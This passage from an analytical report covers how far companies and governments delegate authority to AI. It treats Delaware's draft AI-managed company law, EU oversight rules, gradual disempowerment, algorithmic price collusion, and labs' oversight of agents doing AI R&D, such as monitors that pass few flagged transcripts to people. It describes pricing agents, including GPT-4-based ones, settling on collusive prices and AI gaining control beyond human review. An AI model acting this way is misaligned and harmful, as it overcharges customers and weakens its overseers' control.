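Diella's title doesn't show how much authority it would have. If officials write the criteria for a contract and can reject Diella's choice, it is a recommendation system. If they have to accept its scores, it has real authority over who wins, but whoever sets the criteria has even more. An official who wanted to favour one bidder could require ten years of a kind of experience that only that bidder has, and a system that scored the bids accurately would then choose that bidder.

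### Delaware's AI-managed company

Delaware's proposal would give an AI agent much more power than either of these systems. The state announced an AI testing programme in July 2025 (*Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*), and a committee drafted legislation in June 2026. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had told the state's AI Commission that an AI tool probably couldn't start a limited liability company under the current rules because they require human involvement at several points.

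The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) creates an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), a business that an AI agent manages without routine human supervision. An AIC has no board and exactly one owner, called the member. It can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name, and it may pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

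| Subject | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The agent documents every action in a signed record | Whether any person reads the records |
| Knowledge | The agent and the AIC are presumed to know whatever the agent holds or can derive from its training and abilities | How the AIC could disprove this |
| Intent | The agent is presumed to intend its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences | How the AIC could disprove this |
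| Shutdown | The owner swears that it is able to terminate the agent | Whether anyone tests this beforehand |
| Duration | The trial lasts 30 months and each test at most 24; the Act lapses after 36 | What replaces it |

Without the presumptions about knowledge and intent, an AIC could argue that its agent is only software and has no intentions. This matters for fraud, for example, which usually requires someone to know that a statement is false and intend to deceive. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the scholars Gervais and Nay similarly think the law can assign intent to an AI system's behaviour without treating the system as a legal person.

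The presumption about knowledge is very broad because a large language model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training. Suppose an AIC sells shelving that collapses, and the model could have identified the weak alloy if asked. The AIC would be presumed to have known about the danger, even though a human manager in the same position might honestly not have known.

These rules also assume that people can tell which system is the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether many copies of one model, each with its own tasks and memory, are one agent or several. If one copy reads a complaint about the shelving and another keeps selling it, the answer could determine what the AIC is presumed to know.

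Two definitions in the Delaware General Assembly draft make the trial narrower than most descriptions of it suggest. The chapter on AICs allows a person to own one, but the chapter on the trial admits only "entities", which it defines to exclude individuals. It also allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity. Under a literal reading, an AIC in the trial could sell software to companies but couldn't run a shop like Andon Market, which sells to the public.

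### Who would pay for an AIC's mistakes?

The AIC would be liable for its debts and for the harm it causes. Its owner would be shielded from liability if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act. Adequate capitalisation means, among other things, that the AIC could pay its debts as they fell due and that its assets exceeded its liabilities by a minimum amount. The draft leaves that amount to the secretary of state.

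Despite the shield, the owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Another clause preserves liability under other laws for the owner's own conduct, so a victim might still be able to sue an owner that set up the agent carelessly.

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield works as it does for any limited liability company. The draft is stricter in one respect, because it requires a minimum amount of capital and Delaware doesn't require this of ordinary limited liability companies.

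But the comparison leaves out that a customer defrauded by a human manager can sue the manager as well as the company. An AI manager has no money and can't be sued, so the victim of an AIC has one fewer defendant. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). John Jenkins asks in *Alternative Entities* (2026) why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

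Jenkins also mentions that Ann Lipton, a business law specialist, doubts that the shield would work. The text gives at least one reason for doubt, since it requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that obligation.

Suppose an AIC has $1 million in assets, no debts and a minimum capital requirement of $250,000, and its agent causes $5 million of damage. If the shield holds, the victims share $1 million and the owner loses only its investment. But the damage also leaves the AIC undercapitalised. If the duty to add money applies, the owner has to put in more than $4.25 million to bring assets above $5.25 million. The draft doesn't specify which rule prevails, so a court would have to decide whether the owner gets a nearly complete shield or almost none.

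The draft also gives the owner duties of loyalty and care to the AIC, but only the owner may sue in the AIC's name. To enforce these duties, the owner would have to sue itself, unless a court appointed someone to take over.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, proposed nearly the opposite approach before the draft appeared. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) argues that no company structure should shield anyone from liability for injuries caused by AI. He says courts should follow the chain of ownership up until they find a well-funded company with human investors and a human governing body. If that company doesn't have enough money, the individual investors should pay. He would also make companies strictly liable at first, so that victims wouldn't have to prove that the AI or its owner had been careless.

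In the Delaware trial, each AIC's owner would itself be a company or similar entity, and its investors would usually have limited liability too. A victim who could hold the owner liable might therefore still be unable to recover from its investors. The draft helps by requiring an applicant to prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but this is much weaker protection than Strine's rule. However, Strine's rule would often deter people from investing in AI businesses, including those whose systems are safer than people, because they could lose their savings over a small stake.

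### Reasons for the trial, and for suspicion

Supporters of a legal entity for AI agents argue that agents will do business with or without one. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), the chief executive of Norm Ai, a firm that sells AI compliance software, and Delaware's secretary of state say that an AIC would give victims an identifiable defendant with capital and a log of its actions. They warn that without a legal home in the United States, businesses run by agents would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They add that criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full and that officials could suspend an AIC immediately.

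Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee, told a meeting that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. The second claim seems overstated for a large bank, which is liable for what its software does much as Air Canada was. It is more convincing for anonymous agents with no identifiable company behind them, but whoever runs those agents has little reason to apply to a state committee, provide capital and hand over records.

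The better argument for the trial is that lawmakers know very little about how AI-managed companies behave and could learn from a small, temporary test. The Delaware General Assembly draft would make that harder because it exempts from public disclosure the records that AICs and their owners submit to the state. Outsiders could find out an AIC's name, owner and purpose, but generally not its logs or accident reports. The committee in charge may publish interim reports and must publish a final one.

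Legislators might have to decide whether to extend the Act before they have read the final report. The trial must begin within six months of the Act's passage, so it could end just as the Act lapses at 36 months. The final report can come up to six months after the last test.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay wrote the case for the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the trial and Nay's firm leads the partnership developing the framework. The draft also gives the secretary of state a great deal of control. The secretary or a designee would process applications and could suspend an AIC. The secretary would also chair the committee that hears appeals against suspension and appoint two of its ten voting members.

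Delaware has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees on companies provide about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit", Spotlight Delaware reports. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax. This is a good reason to have someone outside the secretary's office judge the results, though it doesn't show that the plan is bad.

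James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 asking for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

Quinn reports that as of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it needs a three-fifths majority in each house to pass. The draft wouldn't change section 141, so an ordinary Delaware corporation would still need human directors, although it could own an AIC and move part of its business into it.

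### When the law requires a person's involvement

European law sometimes requires human involvement in a decision, but mainly to protect the people it affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

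The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this report's terms, the court considered real as well as formal authority.

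The case concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle what happens if a manager signs whatever their own company's AI recommends. An employee who lost a job that way could at least argue the same reasoning applies.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a looser version. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Companies can now make more such decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The rules are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

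Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The requirement was to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

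Baum and Laux point out that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act require different kinds of human involvement. Many people read Article 22 as requiring someone whose contribution is necessary for the decision, while Article 14 requires someone outside the process who is prepared and able to correct it. A company that screens job applicants with AI may need both, and a single tired manager with an approval button might not fill either role.

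Most boardroom decisions fall outside all three laws because they are about companies, products or places. If the retailer closes store 212 on an AI system's advice, 30 people may lose their jobs, but the system assessed the store, not the employees. The laws may well apply if the retailer then uses AI to choose which of those employees to transfer and which to dismiss. They could also apply if a board used AI to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. A junior employee may therefore have a right to human review of a decision about their job, but no comparable law requires anyone to think carefully about the £60 million acquisition that put the job at risk.

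### The moral crumple zone

A legal duty to involve a person can also leave that person with the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a human who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

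One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, who did make mistakes, but the plant's design had misled them. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led them to believe it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

At the retailer, the blame for a bad acquisition could likewise fall on the analyst who had one afternoon to check the AI's valuation. The retailer could reduce this risk by recording how much time each reviewer had, what information they saw and whether they could have stopped the purchase.

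A moral crumple zone puts the blame on someone who lacked control. An AIC could cause the opposite problem, because the Delaware shield could protect the only party that had control, the owner who chose the agent, set its purpose and took the profits. Strine's proposal to trace liability upwards would help with both problems by directing claims at the people who could have prevented the harm.

On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks during Britain's presidency of the group in 2027. His main concern is the most advanced AI systems rather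 than company boards. But if governments turn the principle into a rule for businesses, they will have to define control, because a rule that companies could satisfy with a signature would mostly produce more people like the analyst.

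## Can delegation go further than executives intend?

A board can have a good reason for each delegation it approves and still lose control of the company's direction. Suppose the retailer with 400 stores lets one AI agent set prices, a second set staffing levels and a third manage the leases covered by the closure rule. The pricing agent raises prices at a small-town store and sales dip. The staffing agent then cuts shifts, so queues lengthen and sales fall further. After eight bad quarters the store meets the closure rule, and the lease agent gives notice. The retailer could close fifteen stores this way in three years without any agent exceeding its limits or the board ever discussing whether to leave small towns.

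Companies run by people drift like this too, though a store manager who loses staff will usually complain to someone. The board can reduce the risk by having one person trace the agents' combined effect on a few stores each quarter. The problem is harder if executives can see what is happening but would fall behind their rivals if they alone stopped it.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

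*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could cause people to lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in AI ability.

One argument is that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and institutions also can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A company that needs staff has to treat them well enough to keep them, and staff can stop a plan by refusing to carry it out. Staff lose this influence if AI does their work.

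Applied to companies, the argument has five steps, and the evidence for them gets weaker as it goes on.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Companies hand more work to AI | Already happening, especially in software |
| Companies that keep strict human review lose to rivals that don't | Some evidence for small, frequent decisions; a forecast for strategic ones |
| Companies need people's cooperation less, so people lose influence | Mostly a forecast |
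| Companies use their wealth to win laws and attitudes that favour more automation | Companies already lobby; that this would prevent correction is a forecast |
| People can no longer reverse the change | A forecast |

*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that AI agents started over 40% of the proposed code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. But starting a code change is very different from deciding what a company should build.

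The study of hotel prices supports the second step for operational decisions, since its model suggested the algorithm would have done better without waiting for managers. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to reach investment and resource allocation. They add that companies will stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, which would make it harder to change course later.

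On the third step, *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI privately advises a chief executive and partly replaces the board's advice. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) argues that chief executives share information with directors partly to get better advice, even though the information also helps directors monitor them. A chief executive who can get the advice elsewhere therefore has less reason to confide in the board. Neither model is evidence that this is happening. Most executives in the central banks' survey had seen no effect of AI on employment.

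### Why two firms might both cut review

The second step can be worked through with two firms. Suppose that two retailers each make £10 million a year and have people review every AI recommendation on buying new sites. The following assumptions apply:

- A firm that stops reviewing saves £1 million a year. It also moves faster, which takes £2 million of profit from a rival that still reviews.
- Without review, the AI has a 5% chance each year of causing a serious mistake, such as buying sites on a bad forecast. Review always catches it.
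- The mistake costs a firm £20 million if it is alone, because it can sell some of the sites to its rival. If both firms make it, neither wants to buy, and it costs each of them £40 million.
- Both firms use the same AI model, so without review they make the mistake in the same year.

A firm's expected yearly profit is then:

| | Rival keeps review | Rival cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | £10 million | £8 million |
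| Firm cuts review | £12 million | £9 million |

Each firm does better by cutting review, whatever the other does. But when both cut it, each expects £9 million, down from £10 million at the start. If they used unrelated models, they would rarely make the mistake in the same year, and cutting review would leave each only about £50,000 worse off. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from sharing a model.

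More generally, call the saving from cutting review *s*, the profit taken from a slower rival *g*, and the expected loss when both firms err together *h*. As long as a mistake made alone costs no more than a shared one, the firms are trapped when:

*s* < *h* < *s* + *g*

Here that is 1 < 2 < 3. The result depends heavily on *g*, the reward for speed. If *g* were £0.5 million instead of £2 million, a firm whose rival had cut review would do better to keep its own review. Speed probably matters a lot when setting prices or bidding for a company that several buyers want, but it matters much less when closing a store, where talks with the landlord take months anyway.

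The example also assumes that review works. If reviewers sign whatever they receive, the AI already has the real authority, and a firm that dismisses them saves money without losing any oversight. Finally, the example assumes that the firms choose only once. Rivals that compete year after year might each keep review for as long as the other does.

CEO Arena gives the competitive step limited support, because one model there gained partly at its rivals' expense, though only in a simulation.

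### Who punishes bad delegation?

The most practical reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that owners, customers, insurers and courts make reckless delegation expensive. In the two-firm example, if cutting review cost a firm more than an extra £2 million a year, the firm would do better to keep it whatever its rival did.

Most of these penalties come only after something has gone wrong. If the risk of a serious mistake is 5% a year, an executive who cuts review and leaves after five years has a 77% chance of leaving before the first one. Owners would see higher profits in the meantime and might well pay the executive a bonus. Customers leave only if they notice a problem, and the C$800 that Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's error would not deter any airline.

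Insurers may be more effective because they can charge in advance. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could pay for a $400 million loss at one company, but not for a mistake by one AI supplier that caused 10,000 losses. Such a mistake would be a much larger version of the shared error in the two-firm example. A company that can't insure against it has a reason to keep reviewing AI decisions, provided the board knows about the exclusion.

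Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these institutions may come to rely on AI themselves. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later essay by one of the paper's co-authors, argues that institutions take care of people mostly because people are useful to them. An insurer that uses a similar model to assess a client's AI might also miss the flaw. But this is another forecast, and for now insurers seem more nervous about AI than their clients are.

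In the forum discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one participant says that technical plans for making AI safe are necessary but not sufficient. Another objects that corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, is relevant to this problem. Corrigibility would help a company that wants to take a decision back, but it would not change the two-firm example, where the executives would gain by not checking their AI systems even if both systems were perfectly obedient.

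*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. The objection seems fair for the later steps. Strikes, new laws or a run of expensive failures could interrupt the process, and executives who had lost money would have a reason to bring back review.

### When rivals use the same model

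When companies rely on the same AI model, it can do harm even if none of them reduces human review. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse firms that rank job applicants. Each firm gains by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but if they all switch to the same one, they can make worse choices overall than they did with less accurate, independent rankings. Rival retailers may face a similar problem, since leading AI models tend to recommend the same fashionable strategies. Advice to move upmarket, for example, is worth less to a retailer if all its competitors have received it too.

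Shared or similar software can also weaken price competition. Unlike a shared mistake, weaker competition benefits the companies at their customers' expense, so the companies have little reason to correct it.

Separate pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices against each other. The programs had no prior knowledge of the market and could not communicate. Their profits reached roughly 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, far more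 than a real company could run as an experiment.

Language models may need much less practice to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

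The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began using pricing software widely in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu compared local markets with two competing stations. In the 2020 version of their study, profit margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both adopted it, which suggests that the software learned to avoid price cuts. The result is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

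RealPage, an American company that recommends rents to landlords, raises a different issue because it received information from multiple clients. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024 and later added several large landlords as defendants. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and occupancy, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. In a 2024 study of pricing software for rented flats, Calder-Wang and Kim found that the software helped landlords respond to changes in demand, including by lowering rents in bad times. They also estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average affected rent.

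In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage's software would stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and any confidential data used to train it would have to be at least twelve months old. The company would also redesign features that had limited rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement covered the federal government's claims but not those of tenants. In the tenants' separate class action, landlords had agreed by October 2025 to pay more than $141 million.

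Using the same software as a competitor is not always illegal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. On appeal, the guests who sued no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another to use it.

Some of the landlords may have wanted only to price their own flats better. Before a retailer lets a supplier's agent set its prices, it should ask which competitors use the product, whether the agent learns from their confidential data, and whether the agent resists price cuts. An executive who checks each recommendation against the retailer's own sales won't discover any of this, because a price that overcharges customers may look excellent in the accounts.

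### AI companies as a test case

AI companies delegate research to their own products and face intense competition, so excessive delegation should appear early at these companies. They have also begun to publish figures on delegation.

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. By the end of November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu was saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind and Kavukcuoglu may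 have used different definitions, or the work may have changed quickly.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from below 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured, though Claude itself did the rating.

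These percentages count pieces of work, so they don't show who sets the direction of research. A hundred small repairs to a program count for more than one choice about what the next model should learn. A person can be counted as contributing to a code change just by correcting a variable name. Researchers could let AI write all the code and still keep full control by choosing every experiment and judging every result.

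Who chooses a lab's experiments helps show how far delegation has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents at DeepMind control part of the computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how large that part is. Even when people make the final decision, they may depend on agents for the evidence. To show who sets direction, a lab could publish who first proposed each of its largest training runs and how often researchers rejected lines of work that agents recommended.

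Figures on oversight have a similar gap. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 reach a person, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Software therefore selects the roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts that people see. Reading every flagged transcript, at five minutes each, would take about 210 full-time staff, so the choice to have people read so few is partly about cost. Reading a few hundred at random would at least show whether the software selects the right ones.

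METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even a precise estimate of speed would not show how much control people kept, because research could go twice as fast whether people chose every experiment or none.

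Companies can set thresholds that are supposed to trigger caution, but they also judge whether their models have crossed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

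There are also signs of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in a newsletter that about 1,337 employees of rival AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. This suggests that some signatories doubted their own company could safely slow down alone, though they may have had other motives. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* concludes that rapid progress towards automated research has empirical support but that its effects are less well understood.

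### Taking authority back

A company that wants to reverse a delegation needs people who can do the work, records that explain earlier decisions, another supplier, and a fallback it has practised. An off-switch isn't enough, as the American trading firm Knight Capital found in August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff made things worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident.

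The people a company keeps have to understand the system as well as the work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that AI developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even once AI does much of that work. Someone at the retailer should be able to explain why the closure rule uses eight quarters and which costs it leaves out. Records should include the options an agent rejected, in a form the retailer can read without the supplier's software, and the contract needs to let the retailer take these records when it leaves the supplier. A second supplier protects the retailer if the first raises its prices or withdraws a model.

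Whether keeping all this is wasteful depends on how likely it is that the agent will have to stop. Suppose a fallback team costs £400,000 a year, and the retailer would lose £2 million a month from when the agent stopped until people took over. If that would take one month with the team and nine without it, the team would save £16 million. It therefore pays for itself if the chance of the agent having to stop is above 2.5% a year.

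Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has publicly reversed part of its delegation to AI. In 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. It also kept the assistant. Klarna could rebuild its staff because customer service agents are fairly easy to hire and train, unlike an experienced property team.

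Zillow, an American property website, took back much larger decisions from its algorithms in November 2021. It had been buying thousands of homes at prices that relied on them, and its forecasts of resale prices proved unreliable. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter, closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Competitors with similar methods carried on, so the algorithms may not have been the only problem. Zillow's executives still had the authority to stop buying, but they chose to leave the market rather than have people set the prices, and the company still had thousands of homes to sell.
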